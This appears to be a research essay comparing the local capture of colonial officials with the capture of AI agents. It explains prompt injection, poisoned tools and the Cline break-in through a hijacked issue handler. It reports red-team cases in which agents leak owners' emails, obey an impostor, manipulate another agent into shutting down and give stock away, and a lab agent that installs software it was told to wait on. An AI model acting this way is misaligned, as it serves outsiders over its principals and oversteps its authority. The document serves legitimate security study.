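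This could have worked because a servant's commercial interests overlapped with the Company's. A servant with his own cargo at Madras wanted safe warehouses, reliable credit and a local governor who left ships alone, as the Company did. If he used his relatives to get them, the Company benefited too, even if he ignored its letters and used its ships to do so. Hejeebu's finding that private trade helped hold servants to their contracts is consistent with this, since a man whose fortune depended on the Company's protection had a reason not to lose his post.

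Veevers's evidence can show that the networks and the Company's power grew together, but not how the Company would have done with more obedient servants, because there is no other Company to compare it with. If Calcutta had followed every order from London, it might have grown more slowly, or it might have grown just as fast and cost the shareholders less. Guardado's work is better evidence of cause and effect because it studies councils that changed by accident, although it deals with a different empire and with posts that the crown itself had put up for sale.

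### Local officers in modern India

The best data on how individual officials behave near home come from the modern Indian Administrative Service. It succeeded the colonial Indian Civil Service, which at first recruited only in Britain, but its officers are Indians who pass a national examination and work for elected governments. These officers count as local when they serve in their home state, whereas a Company servant was a foreigner who formed local ties after arriving. Studies of the service can test whether a local tie changes how an official works, but their numbers do not apply to the eighteenth century.

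The Indian Administrative Service assigns each new officer to a state for life and allows at most a third of a state's officers to be locals. Its members have long argued about this rule. In the 1960s, outside officers told one researcher that local colleagues had asked them to decide a case because family obligations made it impossible for the locals to be fair. But *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance* (Bhavnani and Lee, 2017) quotes an informant in Bihar who complained that officers from the south "steal everything and take it back to Chennai".

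Bhavnani and Lee studied how local officers affected village high schools. They used the service records of 4,793 officers to calculate what share of officers' time in each of about 300 districts was served by locals in the decades before the 1991 and 2001 censuses. Senior officers can lobby for good postings, so a district that was already improving might attract a particular kind of officer. New recruits have little say, and some states assign them to districts by alphabetical order or serial number. Bhavnani and Lee therefore used the share of locals among officers in their first five years to predict the share among all officers, and compared each district with itself over time.

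Raising the share of local officers by one standard deviation (27 percentage points) increased the proportion of villages with a high school by 0.6 percentage points. About 13% of villages had one, so this was a 4.6% increase, or roughly eight extra schools a decade in a typical district. The share of local officers had no such effect on telephones, which district officers did not control. This makes it less likely that districts with more local officers were developing faster anyway.

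The benefit appeared only where people could hold officials to account. Local officers made no detectable difference in districts where fewer than a fifth of people could read in 1971, or where few people bought newspapers. Bhavnani and Lee think informed voters pressure politicians, who can transfer an officer to a worse post. They had expected local elites to divert local officers from their duties where this pressure was weak. The benefit disappeared there, which is consistent with some capture, but the results do not show local officers doing worse than outsiders.

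Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2021) used a different measure in *Organization of the State* and reached a more pessimistic result. In 2012 and 2013 they had 831 senior civil servants, politicians, business leaders, journalists and others rate 1,471 officers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as effectiveness, honesty and resistance to improper political pressure. Officers posted to their home state had usually done better in the entrance examination, so simply comparing them with other officers would have been biased in their favor. The researchers instead used a quirk of the posting rules. Recruits compete for home-state places only with people from the same state and caste category who enter in the same year. A recruit who by chance had no such rival was about 23 percentage points more likely to be posted to their home state.

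Officers posted home in this way scored 0.28 points (0.27 of a standard deviation) lower for effectiveness, about half the gap between officers under suspension and everyone else. They also scored lower for honesty, and the largest drop, nearly half a point, was in resisting improper pressure. Recruits with no rival were also more often under suspension, although that result is only marginally significant.

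Ratings can reflect gossip or prejudice, but the gap in ratings held up when Xu and colleagues compared officers rated by the same person and accounted for whether the rater had dealt with the officer directly. Suspensions are a less subjective measure, though they acknowledge that an officer serving in his home area may have more political enemies who want him suspended.

The penalty for serving at home varied widely between states. It came from states with above-average corruption and was largest in Bihar, Rajasthan and Karnataka. In less corrupt states, home officers did as well as outsiders or slightly better. Long service did not remove the gap in the corrupt states, and the gap was widest among the most senior officers, who had the most power and the most favours to sell.

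The two Indian studies conflict less than they first appear to. An officer can get schools built in his home state and still find it hard to refuse a minister he has known for years. Bhavnani and Lee studied officers running districts, mostly early in their careers, while Xu and colleagues covered whole careers, including the senior posts where the gap was widest. Both found that the effect of a local tie depended on the state or district where the officer served.

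### When does a local tie help the principal?

A tie seems to do most harm when the overseer shares it. Peruvian judges were partners in the business they were supposed to police. In India, *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance*, an earlier version of the study by Xu and colleagues, found that incoming chief ministers (the heads of state governments) favoured home officers from their own home district for promotion. This helps explain why officers with poor ratings still rose late in their careers. There is also weaker evidence that, in the more corrupt states, home officers tended to get worse ratings when more of them had joined in the same year. Newspaper readers in Bhavnani and Lee's districts were a better check because they had no part in any arrangement between an officer and a local family.

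The effect also depends on where the official's private profit comes from. A fur trader whose Cree relatives brought him more pelts made money for both himself and his company. Clive's income from his *jagir* conflicted directly with his employer's freedom to bargain with the nawab. The Spanish governors fall between these cases, because they paid the crown in advance and then took their profit from people the crown also taxed. A useful tie can become harmful when trade declines and there is no longer enough profit for both sides.

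Having no local ties is a weak safeguard by itself. A governor from Spain with five years to recover what he had paid for his office had little reason to care what happened to the province afterwards, and the complaint from Bihar about officers who take their gains home describes the same temptation. An official who expects to live among the people he governs at least has to face them later, though this restrains him only if they have some way to hold him to account.

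Bhavnani and Lee add that local officers may be less useful when results are hard to observe. They doubt that the benefit for high schools, which are easy to count, would extend to the quality of teaching. The Company's directors in London could check a warehouse's work fairly easily, by comparing the silk that arrived with the price they had paid. Much of a Resident's work was harder to check, because they learned about his negotiations largely from his own letters.

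## How can text or a tool take control of an AI agent?

An AI agent can end up serving an outsider without choosing to, because the model inside it cannot reliably distinguish its principal's orders from text in a document it reads for the job. James Kirkpatrick, by contrast, could tell from the seal, the language and the messenger whether a letter came from the Governor-General or from the Nizam's chief minister, so if he favoured the minister, he did it knowingly.

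### Orders and documents in one window

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the tokens before it. Everything in the context window reaches the model as tokens, whether it came from the firm, the user or a supplier. Software adds labels that mark who supplied each part. Developers train models to give the firm's instructions the most authority and the user's somewhat less, and to treat anything a tool fetches only as information. But the labels are tokens too, and the model follows them because it was trained to. Nothing outside the model enforces them.

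Web developers faced a problem that looks similar. In an attack called SQL injection, attackers typed database commands into text boxes on web pages, and the database ran them. Developers learned to send the text separately, as data, so that the database could never run it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix. He argues that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions.

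David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" because of how they work. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fully solve the problem.

A firm can't prevent text from taking control of a model by keeping documents away from it, because then the model couldn't summarise them. The firm also can't simply forbid the model to follow anything written in a document, because a user may want an agent to fill in a form according to the notes printed on it, or to do what a colleague's email asks.

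### An invoice that changes a record

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to summarise the month's supplier invoices and list the ones due by Friday. Her firm has given the agent one tool that opens files in the invoice folder and another that looks up and edits supplier records. The model first produces a request to open the folder. Software fetches twelve invoices and puts their text into the context window, labelled as a tool result.

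Eleven of the invoices contain the usual amounts and dates. The twelfth, from a stationery supplier, also contains a request, addressed to any software that reads it, to give the supplier preferred status in the firm's records. The bookkeeper probably won't see this request, since she asked for a summary to avoid reading the invoices.

If the model treats the paragraph as part of the invoice, it carries on with the summary and perhaps mentions the strange request. If it treats the paragraph as an instruction, its next output is a request to edit the stationer's record. The software that runs the tools checks that this request is correctly formatted and that the agent has permission to edit records. Both checks pass, so the software makes the change and adds a confirmation to the context window. The model then writes the summary the bookkeeper asked for, with the correct totals and dates,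 but her records now list the stationer as a preferred supplier, a change she did not ask for.

The stationer had no permission to edit the firm's records, but the agent did. The stationer used that permission by writing a paragraph, without breaking into the firm's computers. The possible damage therefore depends largely on the agent's tools. If this agent could only read files, the worst result would be a misleading summary. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, point out that chatbots with web access also read hostile text, but an agent can act on it at once. Once an email has gone out, the firm can no longer filter it as it could a bad sentence that nobody had seen yet.

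### The first demonstrations

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first, researchers mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave an early description of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves instructions in a web page, email or file that somebody else's model is likely to read, and never uses the system himself.

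The researchers built a chat application on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with mock tools for searching the web, handling email and keeping notes. Every tool returned content they had prepared, so the tests could not affect real systems. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, on pages stored on their own computers. The planted text steered the models, and in most cases kept steering them for the rest of the session. At the time, Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed certain kinds of forbidden prompt, but it did not do so when similar text arrived in a page.

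The planted text could set a goal without listing the steps. In one test it told Bing Chat to get the user's real name, and the model came up with the small talk and flattery itself. The method worked less well on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Text planted in a software package could influence Copilot's suggestions in small examples but had much less effect in larger applications.

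Greshake and colleagues set out to show that these attacks were possible, so their examples give little idea of how often one would succeed. They also don't explain why a model would follow a passage labeled as someone else's text.

### How does a model tell who is speaking?

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model identifies the source of a passage mainly by how it sounds, and much less by its label. So when a sentence in a web page sounds like a user, the model gives it a user's authority.

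To test this, the researchers looked at the numbers a model computes internally for each token it reads. They took passages of ordinary web text and placed each one under five labels in turn: the deploying firm's instructions, the user's message, the model's private reasoning, its answer and a tool result. They then trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to identify the label from the internal numbers alone. Because the same passages appeared under every label, the probe could use only what the label itself changed inside the model, not typical differences in the text, such as the tendency of users to ask questions or of reasoning to ramble.

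The researchers first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct label, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as the user's message. Although the probe had learned only from labels, the wording was enough to produce the same internal pattern in the model.

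Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations, relabelled the users' messages as tool results, and ran the conversations through four models. The messages still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never above 20% as tool results. If the models had gone by the label, the scores as user text should have been close to zero.

To test whether these internal scores matter for a model's behavior, the researchers wrote false passages of reasoning that imitated the model's own style and concluded that it should comply with a request. Six OpenAI models complied with no more than 4% of a standard set of harmful requests without the false reasoning, and about 60% with it. Absurd reasons worked nearly as well as plausible ones, so the models do not seem to have been weighing the argument. Rewording the passages to keep the argument but remove the style reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

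In one experiment, an agent had to summarise web pages in which researchers had planted a request to send a private file to an outside computer. They kept the request the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which attributed the request to the user. In 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the request scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest.

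The strongest evidence for the explanation comes from the experiment with false reasoning, where the researchers changed the style but kept the argument, and the attack mostly stopped working. The agent experiment shows a correlation, and some wordings might raise the score and also make the agent obey for an unrelated reason. Ye and colleagues found that the link held after they accounted for the author each version named, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. They used the probes on only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may keep better track of who is speaking.

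Most of the models Ye and colleagues tested also resisted ordinary planted requests, those without false reasoning, nearly every time. The researchers attribute this to the models having learned to recognise familiar attacks. That would explain why an unfamiliar attack worked so much better on the same models, but the researchers inferred it from the pattern of results and did not examine the models' training data.

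### Poisoned tools

An invoice can affect an agent only if the agent opens it. A tool's description usually reaches the agent sooner, because a model must read what each tool does and what information it needs before it can choose between them. Greshake and colleagues set up their test application this way, putting the descriptions in the opening prompt with an instruction to check whether any of the tools would help. In such a system, the model reads every tool's description at the start, including those of tools it never uses.

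Suppose the bookkeeper's firm adds another company's currency converter, and the tool's description includes a sentence about how to handle supplier records. The bookkeeper sees a converter in a list of tools. Even if this month's invoices are all in pounds and the agent has no reason to run the converter, the sentence is still in the context window, close to the firm's own instructions, and it reads like guidance on how to do the job.

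*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this danger in tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. A malicious service can hide instructions in its tool descriptions that make the agent send it private data, and the agent cannot tell the service from a legitimate one. Li and colleagues note that the results a tool returns can also carry instructions. If the tool's code is malicious, the agent may hand the supplier list to a stranger without any hidden instructions, even when it chose the right tool for the right reason.

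Approving a tool protects a firm less than approving a document. A firm that has checked an invoice can keep that copy. A tool is often a service that another company runs, or a package that updates itself, so the version the agent uses in June may differ from the one the firm approved in March. A Resident ran a similar risk with a munshi, whose friends and debts could change after years of good service.

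### The Cline break-in

In February 2026, a trusted tool called Cline, an AI agent that writes and edits software, was altered in this way for about eight hours. The person who altered it had probably got in by capturing a different AI agent that Cline's developers used.

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, a site where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 they added an automated handler, built on Anthropic's model Claude, to read and respond to new issues. According to *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could trigger the handler by opening an issue, and the handler could run commands on the machine it ran on. The issue's title went straight into Claude's instructions.

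The handler had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the overnight job that built new releases. That job had access to the credentials for publishing Cline. Someone who controlled the handler could therefore tamper with the shared files and wait for the overnight job to use them.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the weakness and reported it privately on 1 January. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) lists three further attempts to reach the company, on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February. He received only a seemingly automatic reply with a ticket number. He had meanwhile tested the attack on his own copy of the project, which was open to the public.

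Somebody else seems to have found that copy. Bargury (2026) used public GitHub archives and an AI research tool to reconstruct what happened next in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. At 03:51 UTC on 28 January, an unknown account opened an issue on the real project. The issue's title contained instructions for the handler, closely modelled on Khan's test. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to make it look like a user's mistake. Between 31 January and 3 February, the overnight release job failed several times in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of tampering.

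Khan published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the handler within about half an hour and began replacing its publishing credentials, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which programmers download Cline's command-line version. The page Cline used to check showed no active credentials, although the exposed one still worked. On 10 February, someone who claimed to have working credentials emailed Khan anonymously, and he told Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced them all.

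At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, somebody used the surviving credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline on npm. StepSecurity, a company that monitors such releases, flagged it at 11:40. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that somebody had published the release by hand from a user account, without the usual record linking it to Cline's build system. Cline published a clean version at 19:23, marked the bad one as withdrawn at 19:30 and revoked the credential. By then programmers and automated systems had downloaded the bad version about 4,000 times.

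The only change, apart from the version number, was an added command that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's machine. Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Rizwan describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that posed no security risk. Likhith calls it dangerous to install without the user's consent, because it keeps running in the background with access to files and passwords. Neither is a neutral judge, since StepSecurity sells protection against this kind of attack and Cline had a reputation to protect. Installing four thousand copies of a powerful program that nobody had asked for is still serious, even if nobody misused them.

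It is not certain that the attacker got in through the issue handler. Khan considered it the most obvious path but could not confirm it, and Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used it but does not identify the issue responsible. Bargury is confident that it was the issue of 28 January. The suspicious failures began three days later, which supports him, but the account and the files it relied on are gone. He also thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter proving a point, because the same account had tested another company's project the day before.

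If Bargury is right, the AI agent's part ended within minutes. The intruder then used the shared storage and a stolen credential, both ordinary ways to break into computers, and waited nearly three weeks to publish anything.

### No commission and no lasting tie

Cline's issue handler got nothing for helping the intruder, who received all the benefit. In the colonial cases, investigators could look for payments like Clive's *jagir* or the commission Jan Pit's brokers took, but an investigator at Cline would have found no payment to the handler and no friendship with the account's owner.

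The outsider also did not need to gain the agent's loyalty beforehand or keep it afterwards. A banian might lend a clerk money for years, and Kirkpatrick's tie to Khair-un-Nissa's family lasted until he died. Cline's handler, by contrast, started afresh on each new issue, so it could follow the intruder's instructions at 03:51 and then handle the next bug report normally. When Greshake and colleagues reset their test agent, it behaved as it had before the attack until it read the notes it had saved in the earlier session and followed the planted instructions again.

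## Can an AI agent be talked round without a hidden attack?

People have changed what AI agents do by arguing with them, complaining or claiming to be someone else, without hiding instructions in a document. This resembles what happened to colonial officials more closely than a hidden attack does, because a broker or a father-in-law also made his requests directly to the official. But an agent that nobody can persuade is no use for buying, selling or dealing with customers, so the principal sometimes wants it to give way.

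### Requests from strangers

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six AI agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases from the study, along with several attacks that failed. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that the Cline intruder had installed on other people's machines. Each had its own computer in the cloud, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and persistent memory. Each could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

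Each agent's principal was the owner who had set it up. But the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, did most of what a non-owner asked, such as listing, creating and transferring files, even when the request didn't benefit their owner. They mainly refused requests that looked clearly suspicious.

Ash, one of the Kimi agents, gave a researcher its owner's emails under mild pressure. The researcher complained that one of his messages had gone missing, turned down the fixes Ash suggested, accused it of breaching privacy and said time was running out. Then he asked for a table of all the emails since the day before. Ash sent him 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the text of nine emails between other people. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in one of its fictional owner's emails. When he asked for the whole email instead,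 Jarvis sent it with the number included.

OpenClaw's security advice is to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels, but the study did not follow it. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often an agent would give in.

### Guilt and false names

Ash had published a post that named six researchers without asking them. One of them reasonably objected. Ash offered to remove his name, but he said this was not enough. Ash then deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory files, showed him what it had removed and agreed to leave the Discord server. It also began refusing to help anyone else. It refused to delete its whole memory file, although it had offered to earlier. After more than an hour, Ash's owner told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it should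 throw out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash stayed.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress makes them vulnerable to this kind of pressure. They did not test the idea, but it would explain why each concession led to a larger one. Ash had no way to tell from the conversation when it had apologised enough.

Another researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash checked the account's permanent ID, recognised the researcher and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicion and accepted the impostor as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and personality, and let the impostor rename it and reassign administrative access.

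Ash thought it was still obeying its owner here, much like a colonial official who carried out a forged order from London. The guilt case is closer to local capture, because Ash knew the man making demands was not its owner and put his wishes first anyway.

### The constitution

In a more elaborate attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for its Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. On one of these, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

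Ash refused the researcher's instructions about half the time. The researcher reworded them after each refusal, sometimes using Ash's stated reasons, and eventually got Ash to comply in every case. Ash sent another agent manipulative emails to make that agent shut down. It also removed people from the server because a table in the constitution listed them as banned, and it shared the constitution with other agents without being told to.

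Part of this was prompt injection, because the new instructions arrived in a document. But the document had authority only because Ash had already agreed to it. A broker who made himself useful before asking for favours worked in a similar way, though he might have needed years. In the study's chat logs, the proposal for a constitution and the removals from the server happened on the same day, 11 February.

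### Attempts that failed

The same group of agents also refused many requests. One agent refused all of a researcher's more than fourteen variations of fake system messages and role-play. Ash would not forge the sender's address on an email, even when a researcher flattered it and presented the task as a technical challenge. Jarvis, which had given away private emails, refused to alter the stored copies.

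Doug and Mira also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. They checked by asking the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the email said was stolen. They reached the right answer, but their method would have failed if the story had been true. They also rejected the other kinds of proof the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain access to the agents.

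The agents tended to refuse requests that looked like well-known attacks and to grant those that looked like office work. This fits Ye and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to recognise familiar attacks, but supports it only weakly. The researchers all tried different things and did not record every failure, and several failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. Ash also appears in most of the worst cases, so a different group of six agents might have done noticeably better or worse.

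### Anthropic's office shop

In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to get Claudius to misbehave.

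Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was staff, Claudius agreed. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

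The shop lost money, most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic first explained that Claudius had quoted prices without doing any research. It later wrote that employees had goaded the agent into selling at a loss. Both explanations could be true, but only the second involves persuasion, and an agent that never checks its costs will lose money even if nobody goads it.

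Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the second phase, in which the company switched to newer Claude models and let Claudius see what it had paid for each item. The company also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that Seymour had not helped much, partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses.

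Anthropic gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, and to better instructions about discounts. Weeks with a loss became rare. The effect of each change is hard to judge because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up and the employees were getting tired of asking for deals.

Claudius remained easy to fool about who was in charge. While the staff voted on a name for the new chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested it. Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to put Seymour back in the job.

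Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* gave the shop a harder test. They had it in their newsroom for three weeks, with a starting balance of $1,000, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. One journalist made up a company rule, told Claudius that it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) recounts that all the prices dropped to zero.

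A colleague then produced forged minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's powers and all sales for profit. According to the account in To Vima, Seymour discussed the minutes with Claudius and accepted them, and everything was free again. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* puts the losses at more than $1,000, while Slashdot's headline puts them only in the hundreds. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window might have filled up with weeks of conversation. A full context window may have made things worse, but Claudius had been giving in to customers since the first phase.

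### When the other side is an AI agent

The person or AI agent on the other side of a deal may be a better negotiator. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a one-week market in which AI agents bought and sold things for employees. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part and the deals came to just over $4,000, or a little more than $20 each. On average, sellers whose agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more per item than those whose agent ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The employees with the weaker agent did not clearly notice they were doing worse.

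An agent that pays two dollars too much has cost its principal money, but it has not started working for the seller. The principal may find it hard to tell a mistake from a change of side, because both result in a poor price.

In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in 2025, some dishonest sellers' agents invented credentials or popularity, and others planted instructions for the buyers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent their payments to the dishonest seller when it planted instructions, and the two smaller models also paid more to sellers that merely invented credentials or popularity. These models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that models differ than of how a current model would behave.

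### Advice that serves the seller

Sellers can also reach a buyer's own assistant through what they publish about their products. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* on personal assistants that make unprompted suggestions. The seller in their experiment knew nothing about the user and could write only the material attached to its own product. It used that material to tell the assistant to promote the product, connect the product to whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps.

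Those instructions were prompt injection, so nobody persuaded the assistant openly. But its advice to the user still looked good. The facts about the product were true, the reasons were tailored to the user, and the user made the choice. Similarly, a broker could recommend his cousin's silk and say only true things about it.

The assistant ran on GPT-5, and six models played the users. With neutral product material, the simulated users chose the seller's product 10% to 27% of the time across three assistant systems. With the planted instructions, they chose it 61% to 87% of the time.

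Giving personal reasons for the product seems to have made much of the difference. In one system, with GPT-5 also playing the user, an instruction just to promote the product raised its share from 12% to 44%. Adding an instruction to connect the product to the user raised the share to 80%, while adding offers of help instead gave only 34%. In a system that already drew on what it knew about the user, the instruction to connect the two added only about five points. Part of the effect may therefore come from making the assistant do its job more thoroughly for the promoted product alone.

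Wang and colleagues also tried longer conversations, in which the planted goal might be joining an event or taking on unpaid work. In this small sample, the simulated user fully approved the goal in six of 25 tasks, compared with two without the instructions. In the product tests, the seller's product always met the user's basic requirements, and it sold less well when it was worse than its rivals. Real people could be harder or easier to sway than models playing users.

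### An article that nobody meant as an instruction

In one incident, nobody seems to have been trying to influence the agent. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a University of Cincinnati laboratory where one agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and a second, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. When the head of the laboratory asked both about a new software tool, the first recommended installing it immediately. The second objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown a need for it. The laboratory head agreed to wait, and the second agent told the first to stand down. The first agent acknowledged the message.

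About six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. He then asked the agent for the day's insights, and it presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. He replied "continué", by which he meant "keep talking". The agent responded as if he had approved the installation and began it without waiting for an answer. It added 107 components and overwrote the list of its 17 existing skills. It then installed another package for the whole machine and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the machine blocked. Twelve minutes after the episode began, he told it to stop, and it did.

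Cuadros and Maiga use "ambient persuasion" as a provisional name for ordinary material coming before an action that nobody authorised. They say that one case cannot show that the thread caused the installation. Other causes are possible. The agent had recommended the tool before it saw the thread. Its instructions told it to ask when uncertain, but to try to work things out first, and no software restricted what it could install. The ambiguous "continué" may have mattered more than the thread.

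The best evidence that the thread mattered is that the agent had run for about two weeks with the same access and done nothing comparable. But two weeks is short, and the agent may not have faced a similar combination of a rejected tool and an unclear reply in that time. Its own explanations don't settle the matter, because a model can give a plausible account of its behaviour without having access to the cause. The agent first reported a technical failure, and described a breach of policy only under structured questioning.

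The name "ambient persuasion" also understates what was in the thread. The thread was written for human developers and included installation commands for them to copy. The agent may have treated those commands as instructions, which would make this an accidental version of prompt injection. Testing this would require running the same set-up many times with the thread, without it, and with only the commands removed. Cuadros and Maiga call for a controlled experiment of this kind but have not run one.

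Whatever the cause, the incident was probably disobedience rather than local capture. The tool's maker gained one installation, but the agent presented the tool in its messages as a benefit to the laboratory.

### Where does persuasion become capture?

Sometimes an agent is right to give way. An Anthropic employee proposed a contract with the office shop to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both of the shop's agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. Claudius was also right to take up a customer's idea of selling specialised goods by pre-order. But it also lost money by being unresponsive. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

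A reasonable test is whether the principal would endorse the change if it knew the facts, including who asked for it, what they stood to gain and whether they were telling the truth. Anthropic would surely have endorsed dropping an illegal contract. No owner who knew that the board minutes were forged would have let the newsroom shop give away its stock.

The test can also give different results for two parts of the same conversation. Ash's owner would probably have approved of removing a researcher's name from a public post, since the researcher had a fair complaint. But the owner reversed Ash's promise to leave the server as soon as he stepped in.

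Besides the result, the principal has to judge the agent's reasons, going by what the agent knew or could have checked at the time. A user might be happy with a product but object on learning that its seller had told the assistant how to recommend it. A principal can also be pleased with a reckless decision that happened to turn out well.

Suppose an agent is buying timber and the seller says transport costs have gone up. If this is true, a somewhat higher offer may be sensible. If it is false and the agent had no way of checking, a principal who knew the truth would reject the price, but might have made the same mistake in the agent's place. Even a loyal agent can be cheated like this. Claudius had less excuse in the vote over the chief executive's name, because it could have asked for evidence before believing one employee's account of how dozens of others had voted.

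Anyone applying this test will often have to guess the principal's answer. Anthropic wanted its shop to make a profit, but it may not have minded its staff getting free crisps. The test also measures only loyalty, and a principal might endorse an agent that ignores a fair complaint. Ash's owner, for example, told it to throw out anyone who wanted it gone, and made no exception for the people whose privacy it had breached.

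The same test applies to a colonial official. If a Resident had eased a demand because he learned the ruler could not pay, the directors would probably have agreed once they saw the accounts. They would have objected if he had done it because his wife's uncle asked him to. He could have written them the same letter about the ruler's poverty in either case.

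## How fast does each kind of capture happen and spread?

Colonial records seldom show when an official began to serve someone else, but they can provide three rougher dates: his arrival, his first known local tie, and his first recorded act against orders. Historians have the first two dates for James Kirkpatrick, who met Khair-un-Nissa around the end of 1798 and was soon hiding the relationship from his superiors, but they still argue about the third. Records for three other servants of the English East India Company provide all three dates.

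| Official | Arrival | First known local tie | First documented act against orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Cocks, head of the trading post at Hirado, Japan | June 1613 | 1613: rented a house from Li Tan, leader of the Chinese merchants there | 1622: stayed in Japan after the Company's council at Batavia told him to leave |
| Paul Benfield, engineer and moneylender at Madras | 1764 | By about 1773 (uncertain): loans to the nawab of Arcot | 1776: claimed revenues from Tanjore, which the directors had ordered the Madras council to return to its raja |
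| David Ochterlony, army officer and later Resident at Delhi | 1778 | About 1785 (uncertain, inferred from the birth of a son to an Indian mother) | 1825: moved troops to support the child raja of Bharatpur without the Governor-General's approval |

Li Tan told Cocks that he could get the Company permission to trade in China, and Cocks advanced him silver for years to pay for it. The permission never came. These advances mattered more than the lease of 1613, which has a firm date but was an ordinary rental. By 1622 the Company wanted to close the post, which was losing money, but Cocks still hoped to recover what Li Tan owed. Cocks left in December 1623.

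Benfield is the clearest case of capture. The nawab of Arcot, the Company's ally in south-east India, borrowed heavily from its employees, including Benfield. In 1773 the nawab took over the neighbouring state of Tanjore and pledged its revenues to his creditors. When the directors ordered the Madras council to give Tanjore back, Benfield claimed more than £200,000 from it, so his fortune depended on the nawab's pledge being honoured despite his employers' order.

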